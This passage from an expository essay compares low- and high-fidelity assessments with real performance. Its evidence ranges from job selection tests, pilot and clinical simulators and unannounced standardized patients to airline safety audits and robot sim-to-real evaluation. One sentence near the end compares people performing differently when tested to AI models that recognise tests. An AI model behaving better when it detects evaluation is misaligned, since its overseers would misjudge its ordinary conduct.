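A simulator that correlates well with live fire may still predict combat poorly, unless live fire itself predicts combat very well. Suppose the simulator correlates 0.53 with Table VIII, and Table VIII correlates 0.5 with performance in combat, a figure invented for this example. If the simulator is related to combat only through what Table VIII measures, its correlation with combat is 0.27. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.47 to almost 1.

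## Low- and high-fidelity tests compared with later job performance

Few jobs have results as easy to count as hits on a target, so most employers judge a selection test by whether high scorers later get better ratings from their supervisors. They have judged tests ranging from printed questions to full days of role-play this way, so their research compares low and high fidelity more directly than the army's does.

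### Situations on paper

A situational judgment test describes situations from the job and asks the applicant to choose among several responses. An applicant for an office manager position might read that a reliable employee has missed two deadlines in a month. The options might be to issue a warning, ask in private what has changed, give the work to someone else, or wait and see. The test has almost no physical fidelity, and the applicant never has to deal with the employee in person.

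Motowidlo, Dunnette and Carter (1990) called a paper-only test of this kind a low-fidelity simulation in *An Alternative Selection Procedure*. Among about 120 managers, test scores correlated with supervisors' ratings at 0.28 to 0.37. Because the sample was small, the true correlations could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5, but even the middle of that range is respectable for a paper test.

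Deciding what to do is a large part of a manager's work, so the test may have more psychological fidelity than it appears to. It may also partly measure reading ability or general intelligence. *Low-Fidelity Simulations* (Weekley, Hawkes and colleagues, 2015), a review of such tests, concluded that they predict many kinds of performance but that it is still difficult to measure any single trait with them. An employer can therefore know that the scores predict good work without knowing which traits they reflect.

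Test scores can predict job performance years later. *The validity of interpersonal skills assessment* (2012) followed 723 medical students from admission to employment. At admission, they took a video-based situational judgment test of interpersonal skills. Their scores predicted their performance as interns seven years later and in their jobs nine years later, and improved on predictions from cognitive measures alone. Because the students took the test before they had done the work, job experience cannot explain their scores.

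### Doctors who took three tests

It is better to compare a written test with role-plays by giving both to the same people than by using results from two companies, where the jobs and supervisors also differ. Lievens and Patterson (2011) used this approach in *The validity and incremental validity of knowledge tests, low-fidelity simulations*, with 196 doctors who had applied to train in British general practice. The doctors took a test of medical knowledge, a situational judgment test, and the live exercises of an assessment centre, in which trained assessors watch candidates deal with simulated parts of the job.

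All three tests predicted job performance. The situational judgment test improved on the prediction from the knowledge test, and the live exercises improved on the prediction from both other tests. The gain from the live exercises was small, at a few percentage points of the variance in performance according to *Can we get away with using lo-fi assessment to recruit advanced positions?* (2011), a blog post about the study. For example, if the written tests together correlated 0.40 with performance, they would account for 16 per cent of the variance, and three more points would raise the correlation to 0.44.

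A longer written test might have improved prediction as much as the live exercises did. By the formulas for reliability and test length, doubling a written test with a reliability of 0.70 would raise a correlation of 0.40 to 0.43. The live exercises added testing time and new assessors as well as realism, so their whole gain could come from having more evidence about each doctor. One reason for doubt, given in the blog post, is that the live exercises mainly improved the prediction of non-cognitive qualities such as empathy, which doubling the written test might not have done. Researchers could find out by giving a second written test that takes as long as the live exercises and comparing the two gains.

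Lievens and Patterson also found that the situational judgment test fully accounted for the link between medical knowledge and job performance, and that the live exercises partly accounted for the link between the situational judgment test and job performance. Knowledge may help doctors mainly by helping them choose what to do, and choosing well may help partly because it leads them to act well. But the analysis is correlational, and other causal explanations could fit the same pattern.

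Selection complicates all these results because the scheme assesses several thousand applicants a year, but researchers can collect performance ratings only for those who get a place. Suppose that, among all applicants, a written test and a live exercise correlate 0.4 with each other and 0.5 each with later performance. If the 30% with the highest combined scores get places, the two tests will correlate −0.24 among them, because a doctor who did badly on one test must have done well on the other to be selected. Each test's correlation with performance will fall to 0.22. Researchers who know every applicant's scores can correct for this, but the corrected figures depend on assumptions about how the rejected applicants would have performed.

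The sample is also too small to reliably show small differences between the tests. A correlation of 0.3 among 196 people could reflect a true value from 0.17 to 0.42. The study is good evidence that both kinds of simulation predict performance, but weaker evidence about how much better live exercises predict a doctor's performance than a cheaper written test does.

### Writing an answer or acting it out

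A test can copy the situation a worker faces (stimulus fidelity), the response the worker has to give (response fidelity), or both. Assessment centres usually have more of both than written tests do, so comparing the two methods cannot show which kind matters.

In *Understanding the building blocks of selection procedures*, Lievens, De Corte and Westerveld (2015) varied only how applicants responded. The 208 applicants for entry-level police jobs watched situations on video, then wrote some responses and acted out others. Both formats were open-ended. The acted responses predicted performance in police training a year later better than the written ones. They also depended less on cognitive ability and more on extraversion, and applicants found them a richer form of communication. Most of these effects were not large.

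This comparison is much closer to a fair test of fidelity than one between an assessment centre and a printed questionnaire. Both formats used the same kind of video, so better acting or more lifelike scenery cannot explain the result. The result supports Wernimont and Campbell's view that a good test samples behaviour, at least when much of the job is talking to people.

The result has more than one possible explanation. Applicants who act out a response must find the words quickly and control their tone of voice, which makes the mental demands closer to those of police work. But assessors also see and hear the applicants, and may be impressed by outgoing people. If the instructors who later rated the trainees liked outgoing people too, the acted responses would predict the ratings better without predicting better policing. Scoring transcripts of the acted responses would separate these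 explanations, because a transcript keeps the words but removes most of the applicant's manner.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. If the two formats correlated 0.5 with each other, a study with ratings for all 208 people could estimate the difference between their predictive correlations only to within about 0.13.

### Averages across many jobs

Meta-analyses include far more people than any one of these studies. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the average correlations between common selection methods and job performance.

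| Method | Observed correlation | Revised estimate | Older estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Work sample | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.21 to 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Assessment centre | 0.17 to 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Situational judgment test | 0.20 | 0.26 | – |

The revised estimates are higher than the observed correlations mainly because they correct for error in supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same worker often disagree, and Sackett and colleagues usually assumed a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings. The older estimates were higher still, in several cases because researchers had also corrected for range restriction.

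Range restriction is the reduction in spread that selection causes. Employers see the work only of the people they hire, who are more alike than the applicants were, and this weakens the correlation between test scores and job performance. To correct for this, researchers need the ratio of the spread of test scores among applicants to the spread among employees. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread falls to 0.60 of what it was and the ratio is 1.67. An observed correlation of 0.26 then becomes 0.41.

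But most studies test people who already have the job, and whose employer chose them in some other way. The spread of their scores then shrinks only as far as the new test overlaps with the old hiring method:

remaining spread on the test = √(1 − *r*² × (1 − *s*²))

Here *r* is the correlation between the test and the hiring method among applicants, and *s* is the remaining spread of scores on the hiring method. If the employer hired the top half of applicants by an interview that correlates 0.5 with the new test, *s* is 0.60 and the spread on the test falls to 0.92. Correcting by the ratio, 1.09, raises 0.26 only to 0.28.

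Sackett and colleagues found that earlier researchers had often applied a large ratio from a few studies of applicants to studies of current employees as well. One European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests raised its correlation from 0.40 to 0.62 in this way, though 78 per cent of its studies had tested current employees. Sackett's group recommends not correcting when no trustworthy ratio is available, since a slight underestimate is better than a large overestimate.

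Other specialists disagree, including Oh, Le and Roth (2023) in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*. One reason for caution is that a correlation can shrink more than the spread of scores does. Suppose that, among applicants, a work sample correlates 0.33 with performance and the interview in the last example correlates 0.3. Among the people hired, the spread of work-sample scores is only 8 per cent smaller, but their correlation with performance falls to 0.26. The revised estimates may therefore be somewhat low. This matters less when comparing simulations with one another, because most of the studies of all three kinds tested current employees or involved no restriction.

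### Why the estimates for simulations fell

Range restriction explains only part of the fall for assessment centres and none of it for work samples. For assessment centres, the older meta-analysis found restriction in 10 per cent of its studies and none in the rest, so it used 0.9 as the average remaining spread. That average would be right only if everyone hired in the restricted studies had the same score. Removing the correction based on this figure lowers the estimate from 0.36 to 0.32, and adding newer studies, which found weaker correlations, lowers it to 0.29.

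Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, reported the older correlation of 0.54 between work sample scores and job performance, but they left no record of the studies they used. Roth and colleagues (2005), in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, started over with stricter rules and found a correlation of 0.33, uncorrected for range restriction.

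Roth and colleagues also found problems in the review by Asher and Sciarrino, who theorized that a test predicts job performance better the more it has in common with the job (point-to-point correspondence). Asher and Sciarrino had counted some knowledge tests and situational judgment tests as work samples. Some of the studies they reviewed had left out the middle third of people, which would raise a true correlation of 0.33 to about 0.39. In other studies, the person who rated job performance also gave the work-sample test or knew its results. Six correlations from these studies averaged 0.69, about twice the estimate from studies without these problems. The early evidence that high-fidelity tests predict best was therefore weaker than it appeared.

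### What the averages say about fidelity

Work samples predict later job performance best, followed by assessment centres and then situational judgment tests, as expected if greater realism improves prediction. But the gaps are small. Of two candidates chosen at random, the one with the better work-sample score would also perform better on the job about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a situational judgment test.

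The meta-analyses also cover different jobs. Employers use assessment centres mostly for senior positions, where supervisors' ratings tend to be less reliable. One estimate of the ratings' reliability is 0.48 for complex jobs and 0.60 for simple ones. If 0.48 were right for assessment centres, their estimated validity would rise from 0.29 to 0.32, almost level with work samples. However, the reliability calculated from the studies in the oldest of the three assessment-centre meta-analyses was 0.61.

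Structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40) correlate more strongly with job performance than any of the simulations, though both bear little resemblance to the job. Some structured interviews are partly simulations, because they describe a work situation and ask what the applicant would do. But a knowledge test can consist of plain factual questions, so its high correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that a test must look like the work to predict performance.

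Work sample tests can also differ in their kind of fidelity. Roth and colleagues define them as tests in which people perform actual job tasks that are physically similar to those at work, psychologically similar, or both. A mechanic repairing a real pump and a programmer correcting code on an unfamiliar computer could both qualify. The average correlation of 0.33 with job performance therefore cannot show which kind of similarity accounts for the relationship.

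The work-sample studies also provide little evidence about applicants, because 53 of the 54 tested current employees. Experienced employees have practised the tasks in the test, which may raise both their scores and their ratings, while applicants who have never done the job lack this practice. The video test for medical students provides better evidence of prediction in this respect, although it is less realistic.

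Roth and colleagues examined whether work samples merely measure general ability. Work samples correlated 0.32 with ability tests, though range restriction probably makes that figure too low. Adding a work sample to an ability test improved the prediction of performance by 0.06, so work samples seem to measure a little besides ability. They correlated only 0.13 with situational judgment tests, but that figure comes from just three results. If it is right, using both simulations together would give a correlation of about 0.40 with performance, higher than either alone.

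Cost can matter more than these differences. Suppose an employer with ten vacancies can afford to give either a work sample to 40 applicants or a situational judgment test to 200. By the revised estimates, the ten top scorers on the work sample would perform the job about 0.4 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and the ten top scorers on the situational judgment test about 0.5 better. The situational judgment test predicts each person's performance less well, but its lower cost lets the employer choose from many more people.

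### Simulators for choosing pilots

Most applicants for air force pilot training cannot yet fly. One way to test them is with a job-sample simulator, in which they learn a few simple manoeuvres and then perform them. *Multiple Test Batteries as Predictors for Pilot Performance*, a meta-analysis, found that work samples predicted flying performance better than other tests did.

| Type of test | Correlation with flying performance |
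|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.34 |
| Acquired knowledge | 0.19 |
| General ability | 0.18 |
| Motor abilities | 0.17 |
| Perceptual processing | 0.14 |
| Controlled attention | 0.10 |

This is a clearer advantage for realism than the averages for ordinary jobs show. Part of it may come from breadth, because flying a simulator requires coordination, attention and knowledge at once, while each of the other tests concentrates on one of them. If the other five types of test were uncorrelated, combining them would give a correlation of 0.36, as high as that of the work samples. If every pair of them correlated 0.3, the combination would reach 0.25, and the work samples would still be ahead, but by much less than in the table.

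Previous flying experience is another possible explanation. An applicant who has taken private lessons will probably do better in the simulator and in the first weeks of training, whether or not he becomes a better pilot. If experience is responsible, simulator scores should predict performance less well later in training and among applicants who have never flown.

The Canadian forces relied heavily on a job-sample simulator from the 1990s, the Canadian Automated Pilot Selection System. According to the aviation magazine Skies, the test emphasised candidates' "hands and feet", and the number of trainees who dropped out showed that the test alone was not enough to predict success. The air force wanted a selection system that better reflected the mental workload of modern aircrew. A simulator can reproduce an aircraft's handling well but leave out much of the thinking that trainees find hard.

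The simulator may still have been useful despite the drop-out figures. Candidates who did badly on it seldom began training, so nobody knows how many would have failed. If a test correlates 0.34 with success among all candidates and an air force takes the top half, the correlation among the trainees will be only 0.21. To measure the simulator's real value, an air force would have to admit some candidates regardless of their scores, which would be expensive and possibly dangerous for those unsuited to flying.

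### Simulator scores and patient care

In medicine, researchers can compare simulator scores with what clinicians do for patients. A meta-analysis of research up to early 2013 pooled 33 such studies, with 1,203 students, doctors, dentists and nurses.

| Measure with real patients | Studies | Correlation with simulator score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' behaviour | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
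| Time taken | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| Patients' outcomes | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

Simulator scores were clearly related to clinicians' behavior, but their relation to patient outcomes was uncertain. The simulators may still have measured the right skills, because a patient's recovery also depends on the illness, the rest of the team and luck. For example, if surgeons' complication rates over a few dozen operations had a reliability of 0.25, simulator scores that correlated 0.50 with their true complication rates would correlate only 0.25 with the recorded rates.

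The correlation of 0.51 for behaviour may be an overestimate for most practical purposes. The studies averaged 36 people each, and in a sample that small a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be statistically significant. If researchers published significant results more readily than non-significant ones, the average correlation would be inflated. Some studies also mixed different kinds or grades of clinician. Putting novices and experts in one sample raises the correlation, as combining two unequal groups of tank crews did. But an examiner usually has to distinguish between trainees at the same stage.

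How well a test predicts job performance also depends on what the examiner scores. In Crabtree and colleagues' airway study, time on a simulator task poorly predicted performance with real patients. The average for time across seven studies is higher, at 0.44, but the interval is wide enough that speed may predict very little on some tasks. A trainee may be quick because he is skilled or because he is careless, and an examiner could not tell which just by using a more realistic airway.

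Tasks without a fixed procedure have received less attention. In *Simulation versus real-world performance*, Weersink, Hall and colleagues (2019) noted that little direct evidence links simulated and real performance in resuscitation, where a doctor must lead a team and decide what to do next. They scored emergency medicine residents in simulated examinations and in the emergency department on the same scale, which recorded how far an assessor would trust the resident to manage the case. Using one scale avoids the mismatch of measures in Groeger and Murphy's driving study.

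An Australian crossover trial with physiotherapists also used a common scale. *Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* reports a correlation of 0.51 between their scores in simulated and real-patient assessments. The correlations were 0.47 for heart and lung care, 0.51 for neurology and 0.60 for muscles and joints. Judging from the *p*-values, each area had only about 21 assessments, too few to conclude that simulation works better in one area than in another.

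The trial also compared pass/fail results, which matter to a licensing body because it has to decide whether a candidate is good enough to practise. Candidates who passed the simulated assessment had odds of passing with a real patient 7.9 times those of candidates who failed it. If half of those who failed the simulation would pass with a patient, 89 per cent of those who passed the simulation would too. The interval around the odds ratio is wide, from 2.6 to 24, so under the same assumption the true figure could be anywhere from 72 to 96 per cent. Because the trial used a single level of realism, it cannot show whether a cheaper, less realistic simulation would have sorted the candidates equally well.

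## The same task when people know they are tested and when they do not

The physiotherapists in the Australian trial knew they were being assessed with both real and simulated patients, and tank crews know that their shots on Table VIII count. Comparisons like these show whether people who do well in one assessment also do well in another, but not how people work when nobody is assessing them.

Researchers can keep a task the same and change only whether the person knows it is a test. Medicine suits this design because it uses standardized patients, actors trained to present the same medical case to every clinician. The same actor can report a headache to a doctor during a known test or visit the doctor's surgery unannounced. The patient is equally realistic in both settings, so any difference in what the doctor does must have another cause.

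### Thirty-four Dutch doctors

*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) made this comparison with 34 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg. The doctors had agreed to let actors visit their surgeries, but did not know when or how often the actors would come, or with what complaints. At least a year later, four actors visited each doctor during normal surgery hours, one each for a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder and a diabetes check-up. No doctor detected an actor in any of the study's 156 visits.

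Five months later, the doctors went to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors, in rooms equipped like their own. This time they knew it was a test. The researchers asked them to do their best, told them quality would count, not quantity, and put them under no time pressure.

In both settings, the actors reported what the doctor had asked, examined, advised and prescribed. The researchers used national guidelines to classify each action as obligatory, intermediate (harmless but not essential) or superfluous.

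| All four cases together | In the surgery | In the examination | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions (maximum 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 | 0.00 |
| Intermediate actions (maximum 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 | 0.26 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 | 0.05 |
| Total actions | 54.7 | 81.8 | −0.04 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 | 0.49 |
| Efficiency (obligatory actions ÷ total) | About 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
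| Efficiency ÷ minutes | About 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.45 |

The doctors performed about 50 per cent more actions in the examination than in the surgery, though 41 per cent of the extra actions were superfluous. They worked at nearly the same pace in both settings (1.4 actions a minute in the surgery and 1.5 in the examination). Most of the increase therefore came with the extra time they took, but they may have taken longer because they wanted to ask more questions.

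The doctors who did most in the examination were no more likely than the others to do most in their surgeries. Leaving out the superfluous actions does not make the examination predictive, because the correlation for obligatory actions alone was zero.

### Rescoring for time

Rethans and colleagues found a stronger correlation between the examination and practice, 0.45, when they divided each doctor's efficiency by the time taken. They concluded that an examination can predict practice if the examiner takes efficiency and time into account.

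The new score divides efficiency by time. It mostly measures speed, because efficiency hardly varied between doctors in the examination (average 0.60, standard deviation 0.04) while time varied a great deal (average 56 minutes, standard deviation 16). Time alone correlated 0.49 between the settings and efficiency alone only 0.08, so the combined score probably worked because doctors who were quick in the surgery also tended to be quick in the examination.

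The score can also penalise thorough doctors. Suppose one doctor takes five actions in 4 minutes, four of them obligatory, and another takes fifteen in 12 minutes, twelve of them obligatory. Both have an efficiency of 0.8 and perform one obligatory action a minute. But the first scores 0.20 and the second 0.07, even though the second did three times as much of what the guidelines require. Rethans and colleagues cite research linking quick diagnosis with expertise, so speed may partly reflect skill. A licensing body that adopted this score would still reward candidates for finishing early.

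Without the diabetes case, the correlation for the combined score rose to 0.77. The doctors said they would normally spread a chronic disease check-up over several consultations, which would explain why they completed only 34 per cent of the obligatory actions in the surgery. This is a good reason to doubt the case, but the researchers left it out after seeing that its results differed from the others, so 0.77 is probably too high.

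### How much weight the zero correlation can bear

With 34 doctors, the true correlation between total scores could plausibly be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.30. There were also only four cases. If the totals had a reliability of 0.40 in each setting, Spearman's formula would reduce a correlation of 0.6 between the underlying skills to 0.24 between the totals, which is within that range. The study is therefore strong evidence that this four-case examination was a poor guide to practice, but weaker evidence that skill in examinations and skill in practice are unrelated.

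Only 31 per cent of the invited doctors agreed to take part, and the researchers chose mainly those within 30 kilometres of the university. If conscientious doctors were more likely to volunteer, the sample may have been unusually uniform, which would weaken the correlation.

The most serious problem with the design is that the doctors in the examination not only knew they were being tested but were also free of time pressure. Some doctors may be good at picking out the few questions that matter when the waiting room is full, and others may be thorough when they have plenty of time. If so, the ranking could change even if knowing about the test affected none of them. Rethans and colleagues suggested repeating the examination under time pressure.

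### Describing care and giving it

In a written vignette, a doctor reads a description of a patient and answers what they would do. This is much cheaper than using an actor. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (Peabody et al., 2000) compared the two methods with 20 doctors at two American clinics for military veterans. Each doctor saw eight unannounced actors and answered vignettes that matched the actors' cases exactly. The researchers also scored the medical records of the actors' visits. All three scores gave the percentage of the same quality criteria that the doctor met.

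| Source of the score | First study, two clinics | Follow-up, four sites |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced actors | 76.2% | 73% |
| Written vignettes | 71.0% | 68% |
| Medical records | 65.6% | 63% |

The follow-up figures come from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2004). In both studies, the vignettes matched the actors' reports more closely than the records did. The records probably scored lowest because doctors do not write down everything they do, which is a reason for caution when using records as the criterion for a test.

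These doctors scored slightly lower when they knew about the test, whereas the Dutch doctors had scored much higher. One possible reason is that writing out every step is tedious. If knowing about a test raises scores and the written format lowers them, the two effects could largely cancel out and produce misleadingly similar averages. An earlier study by Rethans and van Boven also found similar overall scores when 48 general practitioners dealt with a urinary infection, first presented by an unannounced actor and two months later on paper, but they took more unnecessary actions on paper.

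Similar averages do not show that vignettes can identify the better doctors. Peabody and colleagues recommended vignettes for measuring the care that a group of physicians provides, and found that scores differed between clinics and levels of training in the expected directions. A health service can use that result to compare two clinics, but a licensing body judging one doctor needs the correlation between individual doctors' scores.

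Some doctors may also be able to describe a procedure that they cannot carry out. In *Performance-based assessment in continuing medical education for general practitioners* (Jansen, Scherpbier and colleagues, 1996), 71 doctors took written and hands-on tests of skills such as injecting a shoulder and inserting a drip. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.20 to 0.43 across skills. The correlations were weak partly because the written test had only 6 to 20 questions per skill, which made its scores unreliable.

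### The gap between knowledge and practice

The know-do gap is health economists' term for the difference between what clinicians know they should do and what they do. Das, Hammer and Leonard (2008), in *The Quality of Medical Advice in Low-Income Countries*, reviewed research on this gap from Tanzania, India, Indonesia and Paraguay, using both vignettes and direct observation. Das and Hammer had found that most doctors put far more effort into a vignette than into their normal patients, and that the gap was smaller in private practice than in the public sector.

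Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues (2015), in *The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care*, measured the gap among 340 practitioners in rural Bihar, India, 80 per cent of whom had no medical degree. In an interview, each practitioner heard about a two-year-old with diarrhoea and another child with pneumonia, and could ask questions before choosing a treatment. Each also received an unannounced visit from an actor playing the father of a sick child he had left at home. The child had diarrhoea in 178 of these visits and pneumonia in the other 162.

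| | Interview | Unannounced visit |
|---|---|---|
| Diarrhoea: asked how often the child passed stools | 46.2% | 29.8% |
| Diarrhoea: gave the correct treatment | 3.5% | 0% |
| Diarrhoea: gave potentially harmful treatment | 20.9% | 71.9% |
| Pneumonia: asked about rapid breathing | 24.1% | 27.2% |
| Pneumonia: gave the correct drugs | 8.8% | 13.0% |

The correct treatment for diarrhoea is oral rehydration salts, a cheap mixture that prevents dehydration. In the interview, 20.9 per cent of practitioners prescribed harmful drugs without the salts and another 68.8 per cent prescribed the salts with unnecessary treatments, so nearly 90 per cent were already prescribing something unnecessary. If the researchers classified the visits in the same way, much of the large increase in harmful treatment between the interview and the visits came from practitioners leaving out the salts, which most of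 them had remembered in the interview.

For pneumonia, practitioners did slightly better with the actor than in the interview. Testing therefore does not inflate performance on every task, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot correct for its effect. The two methods agreed to some extent on who was better at treating diarrhoea, since practitioners with higher knowledge scores also treated the actors better, but the researchers found no such relationship for pneumonia.

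The visit also created incentives and pressures that an interview does not, even if the interviewer describes the symptoms perfectly. A father at the clinic is a paying customer who may expect medicine, and more than half of the unqualified practitioners sold drugs. The average diarrhoea visit lasted 1.6 minutes.

### When an observer walks in

Vignettes and visits differ in format, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of being watched. Kenneth Leonard and Melkiory Masatu avoided this problem in the Arusha region of Tanzania by measuring the same doctors' care of their normal patients before and after an observer arrived. They interviewed patients leaving the consulting room about what the doctor had asked and examined. Reported quality was steady before the research team arrived and rose by 13 percentage points as soon as it did (Leonard and Masatu, 2006, *Outpatient process quality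 evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*). The Hawthorne effect is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is watching.

Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, report two findings that make the explanation more convincing. The performance of unobserved doctors at the same clinics did not change. When another doctor sat in silently, the observed doctors soon fell back to about their earlier level, even though the observer was still in the room. An examiner will therefore tend to see a doctor's best work when staying for only one or two patients, but may see more ordinary work when staying all day.

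Leonard and Masatu describe the quality of a doctor's care, *q*, with a simple equation:

*q* = *λ*(*s*) × *θ*

Here *θ* is the best care the doctor could give, *s* is the scrutiny the doctor is under, and *λ* is the fraction of *θ* the doctor delivers, which rises with *s*. Suppose Dr Amani could complete 80 per cent of the recommended steps but normally completes half of those, while Dr Baraka could complete 60 per cent but normally completes nine-tenths of those. Patients get 40 per cent of the steps from Amani and 54 per cent from Baraka. In an examination where both try their hardest, Amani scores 80 per cent and Baraka scores 60 per cent.

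How often this happens depends on how much effort varies. If ability and everyday effort are unrelated and vary by the same proportion, best and everyday care correlate at about 0.7. If effort varies twice as much as ability, the correlation falls to about 0.45. Effort would have to vary many times more than ability to bring the correlation near zero, so differences in effort alone probably do not explain the Dutch result. Having too few cases and different time pressure probably contributed.

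Among the Tanzanian doctors, those in government clinics reacted more to the observer than the others did. Leonard and Masatu take this to mean that doctors outside the public sector were already working closer to their best. The before-and-after comparison covered only 11 clinics, and it relies on the assumption that doctors give the best care they can when observed. They might instead ask extra questions for show, as the superfluous actions in the Dutch examination suggest.

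### Typical and maximum performance

In 1988, the industrial psychologists Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Lawrence Fogli compared supermarket cashiers' speed and accuracy in a short test with their speed and accuracy on ordinary shifts, which the shops' electronic tills recorded automatically. The cashiers scanned groceries in both cases, but the correlations between test and shift performance were low, and the fastest cashiers in the test were often not the fastest on shift.

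The three psychologists called the test results maximum performance and the till records typical performance. People show their maximum when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to try as hard as they can, and work for a short enough time to sustain the effort. The Dutch examination met all these conditions except perhaps the last. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2013) connects this research with an older distinction between selection tests of typical and maximum performance, and classes measures of knowledge and skill as tests of maximum performance.

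A typing test or a mock operation mainly shows what someone can do, which may not be what they will do on an ordinary workday. The National Guard crews' progress over several weekends in the simulator probably reflected their typical performance better than their score on a single test did.

A maximum-performance test can be the right choice. Landing an aircraft with a failed engine is brief and every pilot tries hard, so an airline that wants to know who can cope with it should test pilots at their best. The same test could mislead the airline about who still reads the checklist properly on the fourth flight of the day.

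### Checking pilots and watching them

Airlines have long used line checks, in which an examiner evaluates a crew on a normal flight. The aircraft, passengers and weather are all real, so no simulator can match a line check's physical fidelity, but the pilots know that they can fail the check.

In 1994, Delta Air Lines had just developed a course in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to communicate and share work in the cockpit. According to *Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003), many managers thought that training sessions and line checks revealed gaps in proficiency but not how crews actually worked together. Delta asked researchers at the University of Texas to observe routine flights instead. Within three months, observers had watched more than 450 flights from the jump seat, a spare cockpit seat.

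This method became the Line Operations Safety Audit, and most of its rules are meant to keep pilots from thinking of it as an examination. Observers do not record names, dates or flight numbers. Any crew can refuse an observer without giving a reason, and many refusals are grounds for suspending the audit. Most observers are ordinary pilots from the same airline. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the results to discipline a pilot. After more than 2,200 audited flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no pilot who had been disciplined.

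The LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* gives "angel performance" as the reason for leaving formal checks out of an audit. Researchers quoted by Flight Safety Foundation argue that the threat of failing a line check pressures pilots to fake their capability. Observers who sit in on airline flights do see plenty of imperfect flying. In another study published by Flight Safety Foundation, they recorded 899 deviations on 60 flights, an average of 15 per flight. These included 194 in checklist use and 391 in monitoring.

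These figures do not show how much pilots improve for an examiner, because they include no matching scores from checks. The claim that checks produce angelic behaviour comes largely from people who developed or promoted the audit. The Tanzanian results make it plausible, but it is hard to test on individuals because the audit's rules keep pilots anonymous, so nobody can compare a pilot's audit with the same pilot's last check. An audit can therefore describe an airline's typical flying without identifying the pilots whose check results were misleading.

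Pilots may also fly more carefully for a friendly observer, and one flight may be too short for the effect to wear off. Airlines could use flight recorder data to check for this, for example by comparing the share of unstable landing approaches on audited flights with the share on similar flights without an observer. If the shares were equal, the audited flights would probably be typical, at least in how crews handle the aircraft.

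### What a perfect copy leaves out

The Dutch doctors saw equally convincing patients with the same complaints in both settings, yet the examination failed to identify those who did most in practice. More physical realism would therefore hardly have changed the results. Examiners who want to predict everyday work have to reproduce its conditions as well as its patients.

Time is the easiest condition to copy. An examiner can give doctors as many minutes as they normally spend on a patient and schedule another patient straight afterwards. Stakes are harder to copy, because a test adds some and removes others. The candidate's licence may depend on the result, but a mistake won't leave a child dehydrated or drive a customer away. Paying candidates for good results would only add another incentive that the job lacks.

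People's knowledge that they are being tested is the hardest part of a simulation to remove, and developers of AI models that recognise tests face a similar difficulty. The Dutch researchers obtained consent well in advance and then hid the timing of the tests. This works when an actor can pretend to have a headache, but nobody can safely stage an engine fire on a passenger flight. Frequent hidden tests may also change the work they are meant to measure. A doctor who knows that any patient could be an actor has a reason to be more careful with all of them, which is good for patients but makes it harder to learn how that doctor would work without the tests.

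Researchers could separate the effects of time and awareness by giving doctors two announced examinations, one with their usual consultation time and one with no time limit, and comparing both with unannounced visits. If the timed examination predicted practice much better, time pressure would explain much of the Dutch result. If neither predicted it well, awareness of being tested would be a more likely cause, provided each doctor saw enough cases for the scores to be reliable.

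## Robots tested in simulation and on real hardware

A robot's control policy is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. Unlike people, who learn, get tired and try harder when someone is watching, a policy stays the same between a simulated test and the real task unless someone retrains it. Researchers can therefore run one policy hundreds of times in a simulator and on a real arm, from matching starting positions, and attribute any difference beyond chance to the two settings. They can also give bad policies as many real trials as good ones, whereas employers never see the work of applicants they reject.

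### The visual gap and the control gap

Most earlier work used simulators to train robots. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, used them to test policies trained on data from real robots. This removes one source of misleading scores, since a policy trained in a simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's flaws. Their test suite, SIMPLER, imitates two common laboratory set-ups. They did not try to replicate these exactly and wanted only enough realism for policies to rank in the same order in simulation as in reality.

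The sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real results, can be divided into two parts. The visual gap is the difference between what the camera shows in simulation and on real hardware, a matter of physical fidelity. The control gap is the difference in how the simulated and real arms respond to the same command, a matter of functional fidelity.

To narrow the control gap, Li and colleagues replayed commands recorded from a real robot and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a drink can that the real one had picked up. To narrow the visual gap, they pasted a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects and copied real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.

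### Two measures of agreement

Li and colleagues measured agreement with the Pearson correlation, *r*, but saw two weaknesses. A simulator that ranks policies correctly still gets a lower *r* if its scores are not linearly related to the real ones, and when policies are about equally good, a few lucky trials can change *r* drastically.

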